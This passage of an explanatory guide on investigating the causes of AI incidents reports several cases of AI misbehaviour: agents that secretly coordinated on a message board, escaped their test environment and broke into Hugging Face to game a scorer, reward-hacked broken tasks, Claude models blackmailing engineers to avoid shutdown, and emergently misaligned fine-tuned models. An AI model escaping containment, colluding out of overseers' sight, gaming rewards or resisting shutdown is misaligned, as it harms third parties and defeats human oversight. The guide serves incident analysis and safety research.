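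A simpler search can also find suspected causes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, had a language model describe the features of each prompt and response in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, then looked for prompt features that often came with an unwanted kind of response. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used very formal words. "Elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Retraining the model without that dataset would test whether this correlation is causal.

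### Retraining without the suspect

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected influence, keeping everything else the same, and measure the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of Anthropic's standard process. If staff suspect one reinforcement-learning environment (a set of tasks with a way to score them), they train with and without it.

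Murray and colleagues used such a test to explain why Tülu 3 rejected true claims. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin had not invented it. Its training data included about 250 questions about false inventions, such as James Watt's aeroplane, each with a response rejecting the claim. The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them or adding questions about true inventions reduced the error. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

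Replacing or reversing an influence can be more informative than deleting it, because deletion also changes the amount of training. Blank and colleagues suspected that sycophancy came from OLMo 3's preference pairs in which the larger Qwen3-32B had written every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Both datasets contained the same text, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

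If an investigator does delete data, they should also retrain a second model after deleting the same amount of data at random. Nautiyal made this comparison in an earlier version of the "frobnitz" experiment. Removing the responses that had received the planted reward lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of other responses did not change the rate in any run.

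One retrained model is not enough, because training involves chance. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 points. If an investigator trained three models with a suspect and three without it, and the results varied this much, the standard error of the difference would be

30 × √(2/3) ≈ 24 points

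A real effect of 30 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take 18 models in each group. Testing each model on more prompts would not help much, because the variation is between models. It can help to start both versions from the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and compare them in pairs.

Cost is the main limitation of retraining tests. OpenAI described each GPT-4o update as new post-training, so a test of the reward based on user ratings could start from the existing pretrained model. Testing the fresher data would cost more if that data had entered during pretraining. A developer can save money by using a smaller model or a shorter run, but the result may not carry over to the full system. Murray and colleagues, for example, left reinforcement learning out of their retraining tests, and found early signs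 that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what a model learned in fine-tuning.

### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

An investigator will naturally suspect training data that resembles the bad behaviour. Several recent experiments suggest that the list of suspects should be longer.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data.

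*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned another model on the same vulnerable code but with prompts that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore did not explain the effect, and an investigator who examined only the training responses would have missed the difference.

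Dubiński and colleagues later found that misalignment can remain hidden after an apparent repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the coding data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour also gave misaligned answers when the instruction was added.

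A retraining test therefore needs some prompts that resemble the suspect data, because good behaviour on ordinary prompts can be misleading. Removing all the suspect data is also a better test than reducing it. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. An investigator who halved the suspect data might therefore see the behaviour get worse and wrongly conclude that the data wasn't the cause.

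*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes when a different judge scores the same answers. An investigator should use the same judge and threshold for every version of a model.

Reinforcement learning may have similar effects. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in its production training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 invented documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked.

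Both sizes of the Olmo model learned to cheat, but the misalignment was inconsistent. Averaged over six tests, the misalignment rate was 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of the smaller model, and 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs of the larger one. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The smaller model's rates on that test were 65% and 39%.

Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. For the larger Olmo model, cheating significantly increased misalignment over this baseline. The smaller model became slightly more misaligned even with the cheats disabled, so the evidence that cheating caused the rise was weaker. The invented documents alone made the larger model more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Without these comparisons, an investigator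 could have blamed the cheating for effects of other parts of the training.

Subliminal learning is even harder to detect by reading data. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes says its favourite animal is the cat.

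Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the fine-tuning method and the system prompt. It appeared with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. An investigator who suspects this kind of transfer should find out how the developer fine-tuned the model, and run the test with the system prompt used in training.

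### A missing influence

The cause may also be something that training lacked. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Another part of training, such as the part that builds skills, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science-fiction stories about dangerous AIs.

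They tested the third explanation mainly by adding training. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that the model could use in the test scenarios. They first added about 10,000 examples in which the assistant refused to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4 only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (pieces of text) lowered it to about 1%.

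A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens worked equally well, although it looked quite different from the test. In it, the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues then remade this dataset, leaving out one step each time. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19%. Leaving out the step that improved the users' prompts made little difference.

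In another experiment, adding documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs to Claude's training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Leaving out one existing influence at a time could not have revealed that this material was missing.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The experiments show that better safety training could have prevented much of the behaviour, so the gap passes the but-for test. They are weaker evidence against the other explanations, because a remedy can work whatever caused the problem. Part of the case against those explanations is that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they could not reveal a side effect of training for skills. Leaving out some of the skills environments would be a better test.

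### When no single change is a but-for cause

OpenAI suspected that several changes together had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The but-for test can fail in such a case. In an invented example, three training changes each add 5 points to a harm score, and the company's limit is 8. With all three changes, the score is 15. Removing any one leaves a score of 10, still over the limit, so none is a but-for cause of the breach. Yet removing any two lowers the score to 5 and prevents the breach.

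With the same numbers, developers who tested each change separately before release would draw the wrong conclusion, because each change would score 5 and pass. OpenAI's account of the April update fits this pattern.

Recording the score itself, instead of only whether it exceeds the limit, can show whether each change contributed. In the example, removing any one of the three changes lowers the score from 15 to 10, so all three contributed. But this works only if the effects are additive. The table compares the example with two other patterns that give the same final score.

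| Changes present | Effects add up | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Any two | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| All three | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If all three changes are needed, removing any one reduces the score to 0. Three investigators could each test a different change and claim to have found the root cause, and each would have found a real but-for cause. If any one change is enough, removing just one has no effect on the score, so none of the three appears to be a cause.

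To distinguish these patterns, an investigator has to test combinations of changes. A complete test requires training a model for every combination, which means 2ᵏ models for k changes. The three changes that OpenAI named in the April update would require eight models. The March and April versions could roughly serve as the models with none and all of the changes, leaving six to train. But the update included other changes too, and testing ten would require 1,024 models, not counting repeated runs.

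A plan that needs fewer models is to train one with none of the changes, one with all of them, one with each change alone, and one with each change left out. For ten changes this takes 22 models, and it can tell apart the three patterns in the table. It can still miss more complicated ones. Suppose the harm needs change C together with either A or B. No change causes harm alone, and removing only A or only B makes no difference because the other is still there. Removing C does prevent the harm, so the tests would identify C but miss A and B.

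To find a repair, the investigator can start from the old version and add the changes one at a time, keeping each one only if the score stays under the limit. This requires training at most one new model per change, not counting repeated runs. In the first example, adding A gives a score of 5, so A stays. Adding B or C would then raise the score to 10, so both are left out. If the investigator had started with B, the procedure would have kept B and excluded A and C. It finds a set of changes whose removal prevents the harm, but the excluded changes are no more to blame than the one it keeps.

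Some attribution methods divide the responsibility among the changes instead. A change's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the changes. Kowal and colleagues note that calculating these values for training data takes a prohibitive amount of computation, even with small models. The method would also give each change 5 points in all three columns of the table, although the columns need different repairs. Removing one change is enough in the second column, but the third requires removing all three.

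"No single root cause" is the correct finding when tests show that several changes contributed to the harm and none explains most of it. In the first example, the investigator should report that each change added about 5 points and that at least two must be removed. If each change's effect is proportional to its strength, halving all three would also work, because the score would be 7.5. An investigator who has tested only single removals and found nothing should call the result inconclusive, since the real cause may not have been on the list.

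It also helps to check whether one decision led to many small influences. Blank and colleagues could not find a small group of examples responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy, so there was no single root cause among the examples. But most of the increase came from pairing a highly sycophantic model's responses with those of a much less sycophantic one, and the developers could have chosen a different pair of models.

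## Deciding where the analysis may stop

Every cause has causes of its own. If an investigator traces a model's sycophancy to one set of preference pairs, someone can still ask why the developers chose those pairs and why nobody noticed the effect. An analysis therefore needs a stop rule, a criterion for when to stop asking. Rasmussen's *Event analysis and the problem of causality* argues that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on such a rule, and that the rule is pragmatic. It depends on what the investigator needs, because nothing in the accident itself determines where to stop.

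Investigators seldom write down their stop rule. *Stop Rules*, an article on the diving-safety site The Human Diver, describes a 2010 study of 22 accident investigators from fields such as rail, shipping, nuclear power and patient safety. When asked what determined where they stopped, they most often said, in various ways, that they stopped where a fix became available.

### Why the usual rules favour deployment causes

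Besides stopping at an available fix, investigators tend to stop at a cause they recognise, at the limit of their authority, or where their data run out. In an AI incident, all of these habits lead them to stop at the deployment layer. Most software engineers have seen a bad configuration change, but few have seen a reward signal go wrong. An engineer can edit a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model may take weeks. A company using another developer's model can change only the deployment, and its logs may record the minute a setting changed but not what a reward signal did.

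The but-for test can then make the analysis seem complete. As in the swap-test example, reversing a deployment change may make a failure much rarer without giving the investigator a reason to look for a second cause in the model. A prompt change may even work without pointing to a cause, as with OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o.

Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause that their method is designed to find. Safety researchers call this "What You Look For Is What You Find". The Institution of Chemical Engineers points out that every method rests on some model of how accidents happen, and that people rarely recognise the model they are using. The findings then determine which repairs are proposed. If an investigation form has boxes only for human error, equipment and organisation, nobody will propose a repair to the training data.

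IChemE also lists time, resources, political pressure and the search for liability among the limits on an investigation's depth. Investigators who are looking for someone to hold liable are more likely to blame an incident on an employee who edited a prompt than on ten million honest ratings.

### A fix that held for one route

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer accompanying technical report give enough history to show where the first analysis stopped.

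The agents were supposed to work separately, but in May, during training, some began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By the end of the month, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviors. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

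On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down. The security team opened an incident the next day. Over 5 and 6 July the team blocked the known weakness, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding it also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

This analysis was complete by the rule of the available fix. The responders had looked for signs of an intrusion, found an unauthorised account and some altered settings, and removed them. They had not asked why the agents were doing this. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the response did not see the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages in May.

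The fix worked for the route it covered, and early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. On 8 July the agents got out through a different, previously unknown weakness and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The repair unintentionally tested one suspected cause, a known weakness, by removing it. The behaviour came back within two days, so the weakness was not necessary for the behaviour. This does not show that training was the cause, because the tests also resumed with the same difficult tasks and without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Either could have produced the behaviour again.

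### What the later inquiry found in training

OpenAI then reviewed millions of transcripts from training and testing, using AI monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not meant to touch. Some completed their tasks this way and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

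OpenAI attributes the communication to training in which agents were allowed to work together through a collaboration tool, and believes that they generalised from this permitted channel to improvised ones. This would be a diffuse training influence, because rewarding teamwork is reasonable. The probing came from a more specific source, tasks that were accidentally broken. One agent had to give a post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent bypassed the interface, changed the time and received the reward.

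Deployment and training causes partly overlap here. The research model had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. It could therefore learn to exploit this weakness in the environment, and closing it in July could not undo whatever the model had already learned. OpenAI has not measured how much the model learned this way.

The evidence for a training cause is suggestive. OpenAI says that the reinforcement "may have contributed", but it does not report retraining a model without rewarding the probing. It had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising these behaviours, so the review was likely to find them and could have missed others. The monitor changes alone would not make the rate of probing climb during a run if the same monitor scored all of it, but the published graph covers only part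 of one run. An investigator could fairly record reinforcement in training as a probable cause, though the size of its effect is unknown.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

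(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that were allowed to reason longer also joined the board more often. Removing the impossible tasks might well have prevented the incident. But users also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, so an analysis that stopped at the test's design would not show how the same model behaves in those cases.

### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI's own measurements support the case for stopping at the deployment layer. After the incident, the company built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting these tasks. With the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT, this rate could fall more than 100-fold. A preliminary experiment with the production version of Codex gave a similar result. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged many of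 the dangerous steps.

If these results hold, the incident probably would not have happened with the production setup in place, and OpenAI's customers faced a far smaller risk than the attack suggests.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes similar effects in other companies' models. Gemini 3 Pro, told to use only one tool, broke the rule when that tool was corrupted, which looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions said what to do if the tool failed. Kimi K2 Thinking, asked to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, often included the answers to the practice questions. It stopped when the harness made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. An investigator who had assumed a learned tendency to deceive would have searched the training data for a cause that may not have existed.

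How much protection a hundredfold reduction gives depends on how many agents are running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 finds a new way out and a company runs 20,000 agents. It should expect about 20 escapes. After a hundredfold cut it should expect 0.2, and the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%

After ten such batches the chance is 86%. This calculation assumes that agents act independently, which is reasonable only until one of them shares what it has found. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that a single agent started the main message board in July and that more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. When agents can share findings this way, the chance of a first success matters more than the average rate.

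The hundredfold figure is also hard to assess. OpenAI says the propensity "can" fall this far, but does not give the two rates, the number of runs, or the name of the model it tested. It had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and told the outside investigators that its own researchers could not use it, so the result may describe a different model.

The production setup was also missing for a reason. OpenAI turns safeguards off in some tests to find the limits of what a model can do, and the unauthorised messages first appeared in training, where agents do not run inside the ChatGPT product. A deployment fix can therefore protect customers well but still not cover the setting where this incident happened.

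### One week in scope

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version made no such check. An analyst who stopped at "the answers were online" would recommend hiding the answers, which would have left the agents with the same reason to attack.

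OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so the outside investigators mostly saw one week. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the earlier episodes in May and June training runs, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They also could not run the research model, so their report neither confirms nor contradicts the training explanation, which only OpenAI has examined.

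The volume of text also limited the analysis. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but acknowledged that they might have missed some.

On the forum LessWrong, some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that its remit was too narrow. One noted in OpenAI's defence that the company had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers used. Anyone repeating the test would need that prompt to separate the effect of the instructions from the model's effect.

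### Grok's prompts and code

xAI explained several of Grok's failures in 2025 by changes made around the model. Ezell and colleagues cite its statement on the altered system prompt of May 2025. xAI called the change unauthorised, said that someone had got around its review process, and promised to publish its prompts and add checks.

This explanation is convincing because the instruction concerned the same political topic that Grok kept raising, but it leaves open who made the change and why one person could make it. The second question had already come up three months earlier, in February, when an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for another unapproved edit. That edit told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Removing it corrected Grok's answers but did not stop employees from bypassing review.

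On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the chatbot. The update added instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions in experiments. Such experiments are much better evidence than timing alone, and they support the claim that the lines were a but-for cause of the posts.

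xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, which does not follow. The instructions did not mention Hitler. The model produced that content when told to be blunt and match the tone of the conversation, and another model might have been merely rude. Running several models with the same instructions and the same posts would show how much of the behaviour was particular to Grok. The statement included no such comparison.

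A few days later, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. This time xAI described a tendency of the model, but its remedy was again to change the prompt. xAI did not say whether the tendency would return under a different prompt.

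### How far up to go

An analysis can stop at the deployment layer for good practical reasons. Engineers can make a deployment fix within hours and measure its effect the same day, while an explanation based on the model's training can remain unproven for months. For a product with one prompt, a few tools and little capacity for harm, a well-tested deployment fix may be enough.

Other researchers think investigators have to find the learned tendency. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July record supports this view, since agents blocked from one route found another. The goblin inquiry does too, since the habit came back in the next model.

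Kroll and colleagues would say that an analysis that ends at "the model learned to cheat" also stops too soon. They argue that many technical approaches to AI safety push responsibility on to front-line developers and users. Their leading example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal would fail in the cold. But some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the risk, so the harder question is why the organisation missed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this to a "normalization of deviance", produced by social, organisational and political conditions that undermined safety concerns and that a better seal would not have changed.

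Knowledge was scattered at OpenAI too. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff let a test continue in June, and the leaders responding in July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident, and says it is still reviewing how those weaknesses arose.

Kroll and colleagues would have that review examine incentives. They warn that people can come to do risk management for its own sake. An incident process that counts closed weaknesses would have recorded 6 July as a success. An investigator should ask what consequences a team would have faced for stopping a test, and who was waiting for the results when testing resumed on 7 July. There is no public evidence on either point, so the investigator would need to ask in interviews.

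Investigators can resolve part of this disagreement by separating the behaviour from the harm. If staff had halted the tests in June and kept them halted, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July. Poor escalation is therefore a plausible but-for cause of the attack. It cannot explain why the agents were trying to get out, because they had begun before anyone had a warning to escalate. Training may explain the attempts, but not why OpenAI took until 19 July to notice the break-in. Investigators of a serious incident need to explain both the behaviour and the harm, and if they explain only one, they should state which.

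### Closing questions

Investigators sometimes have to stop because they run out of time, money or access. That is acceptable if the report gives the reason and does not present the last cause found as the deepest one. Three questions help investigators decide whether an analysis is ready to close.

**Would the behaviour return if someone removed the fix or changed the setting?** The investigator should run the model without the fix, then with the fix in situations the fix was not designed for. For the Hugging Face incident, the investigator could run the agents in a sealed copy of the test environment, with harmless decoys in place of real weaknesses. If the agents still try to exploit the decoys, the fix has blocked one route without removing the tendency. For Grok, the investigator would try a range of ordinary prompts that ask for bluntness or humour. If only the exact lines that xAI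 withdrew produce extremist posts again, the prompt is an adequate explanation. If many harmless-looking prompts produce them, the investigation should continue into training.

**Does the cause explain why this model did it and not its predecessor?** Competition and missing rules failed this test on the GPT-4o map. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but those percentages also depend on how many agents ran each model overall. The investigator needs the share of each model's agents that took part, measured on the same tasks and with the same reasoning effort. Both models faced impossible tasks in the same environment with reduced safeguards, so a difference between these rates would point to training. If the rates are equal, the shared conditions are more likely causes, as is any training the two models had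 in common.

**What was out of scope, and who decided?** Missing records limit every investigation, but exclusions chosen by the company under investigation need particular attention. The investigation report should list each exclusion beside the conclusion it affects. In the Hugging Face case, the report would note that no outsider has checked the finding about reinforcement in training. It would also list the decision to resume testing on 7 July as unexplained, because the outside investigators were not asked about it and OpenAI has not published its reasons.

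## Turning causes into corrective actions and a report

A corrective action is a change that an organisation makes in response to an investigation's findings, to stop the incident from happening again. Each action works on one layer and can leave causes in the other layers untouched, as the table shows for the GPT-4o update.

| Layer | Possible action | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Edit the system prompt, or restore the previous model | The data and rewards that will shape the next version |
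| Training | Give users' ratings less weight, or stop rewarding them | Any other source of sycophancy |
| Evaluation | Test for sycophancy before each launch | The tendency itself, which the test can only reveal |
| Organisation | Give one person the authority to stop a launch over a poor result | The tendency, and any gap in what that person knows |

OpenAI needed the deployment fixes immediately and was right not to wait for a full explanation. But a patch can stay in place long after people have forgotten its purpose, so whoever adds one should record which test result would justify removing it.

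How well a change to training works depends on whether the causal finding behind it is correct. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratings reward was the main cause, and that removing it would then prevent 90% of recurrences. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. A release test that catches 70% of sycophantic models, whatever made them sycophantic, would prevent 56% if managers acted on 80% of its warnings. If the two actions succeed or fail independently, doing both would prevent about 80% (1 − 0.46 × 0.44). These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why it is useful to add a release test to a training change when the cause is uncertain.

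### What hospitals did with their findings

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required root-cause analysis after the most serious events since 1997, so health care has a long record of what such analyses lead to. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which a patient received the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, set up a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

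*RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, published by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), helps to explain this failure. It ranks actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Stronger actions include tubing that can connect only the correct way. Checklists, software alerts and extra staff are intermediate. Training, warnings, new policies and double checks are weaker. By this scale, most of the hospital's plan was weak, and none of the actions listed kept a second lens out of the room.

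Weak corrective actions are common. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 analyses from one US teaching hospital over eight years. Only 106 proposed any solutions, most often training (20%), process changes (20%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15%). These percentages are rough, since the paper gives the total number of solutions as 731 in its abstract and 499 in its main text. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the hospital's counting policy was effective, blamed human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The hospital analysed every case of an object left in a patient, but such cases kept occurring throughout the study.

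The results were worse in Hong Kong's public hospitals, where the five whys and fishbone diagrams were the most common tools. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) rated 2% of 760 recommendations from 214 investigations as strong, 15% as medium and 82% as weak. Training and education made up 61%. The investigators had attributed nearly half of the root causes to staff behaviour, and the usual response was to re-educate the staff involved or share the incident at a meeting.

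*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from existing studies and classified fewer than 7% as strong. None of the studies described a specific method for deriving recommendations from causes. Without one, a team can analyse an incident carefully and still choose its corrective actions by habit.

A better method of analysis may not solve this problem. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) examines an English mental-health trust that replaced root-cause analysis with a systems-based approach. Administrative controls, the weakest category on the study's scale, made up 82% of recommendations before the change and 89% after it. The increase means little because there were only seven reports of each kind, covering different types of incident, but the figures show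 no improvement. An AI company that replaces the five whys with CAST may still produce mostly weak recommendations, such as reminders.

A weakness of the scale is that it rates actions by their type rather than their measured effect. Lea and colleagues found little evidence that investigations or their recommendations improve safety. This may be partly because hospitals never carry out many of the recommendations. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that between 45% and 70% are implemented.

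### Rating OpenAI's promises

To adapt the hospital scale to AI, an investigator should ask whether an action depends on the model's compliance as well as on people's memory. A new line in a system prompt is a software change, which IHI would call intermediate, but it works more like a reminder because the model may not follow it. Removing a reward doesn't depend on anyone's memory or the model's compliance.

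On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised several changes to its process. The ratings of these changes in the table are judgements made for this analysis, based on OpenAI's descriptions.

| Promise | Strength | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Intermediate | A limit on the score, with software that refuses to release a model above it |
| Treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch | Weaker | One named person who must approve the model's behaviour before release |
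| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Weaker | A right for testers to hold a launch until somebody answers their objection |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with users in some cases | Intermediate | An alpha test for every personality update, with measures other than approval |
| Tell users about updates and known limitations | Weaker | Nothing, since a warning can't change the model's behaviour |

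The second promise may matter more than its rating suggests. OpenAI committed to blocking a launch based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which is the situation it faced in April. But people still have to follow that policy when a launch is close and the test results are attractive. If the release software requires a recorded approval, they don't have to remember the policy, although the approver can still make a bad decision.

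Critics complained that OpenAI had not ruled out using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward again, and they wanted the company to use such ratings only to assess models. The complaint is accurate, because none of OpenAI's promises covers the reward. OpenAI may have changed the reward without announcing it, but its published plan would detect a sycophantic model without making one less likely.

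Dropping the reward would be a strong action against a cause that is only probable. It would also remove a useful training signal, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real error. The critics' proposal would keep some of that signal's benefit, because developers could still read the complaints, and the ratings would be a more independent check on a model that had not been trained on them. A possible compromise is to train only on the thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI would have to test that version for sycophancy too, because users may also give a thumbs-down to an answer that correctly disagrees with them.

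### Checking that a fix works

IHI advises giving each action a deadline, at least one measure of success, and one responsible person with the authority to carry it out. A committee should not be responsible for an action because shared responsibility makes it easier for everyone to leave the work undone.

A process measure shows whether people carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. In IHI's example, a hospital introduces technology to get staff to use hand gel. The process measure is how often staff use the gel in 100 observed encounters, and the outcome measure is a 20% fall in infections passed on by staff. For a sycophancy test, the process measure could be the share of launches that included the test. The outcome measure should be how often the released model endorses bad plans, because a company could run the test before every launch and still release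 sycophantic models.

An investigator can begin checking a fix by rerunning the original cases on both the old and repaired versions. Testing only the repaired version is misleading, because the incident file contains only cases that have already failed. If a prompt produces flattery 20% of the time, a single rerun will pass 80% of the time even without a fix.

The number of runs limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 such runs rule out a rate above about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

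The repaired model also needs tests in similar situations, because a fix can be too narrow, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude on examples close to its test scenarios. For sycophancy, these tests would include different wording, longer conversations, stored memory and topics that were not in the complaints.

Fixing one risk can also create another, which Peerally and colleagues call "risk migration". A model trained to resist flattery might dismiss good plans or contradict users who are right, much as Tülu 3 learned from questions about false inventions to reject true ones. The test set should therefore include sound business ideas as well as bad ones like the soggy cereal cafe.

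If the developers have changed the training, they should test the new model with the emergency patch removed. If the failure rate stays low, they can retire the patch. If it rises, the patch is still preventing some failures, and every product that uses the model needs it. Companies that build on a model often write their own system prompts, so a patch in ChatGPT's prompt would not protect their users.

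The test should become part of the release checks for later models, because a behavior can return in the next model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. Restoring an older model needs the same follow-up, because it can only bring back the older failure rate. The restored version of GPT-4o, for example, was probably already too sycophantic.

### What the report should contain

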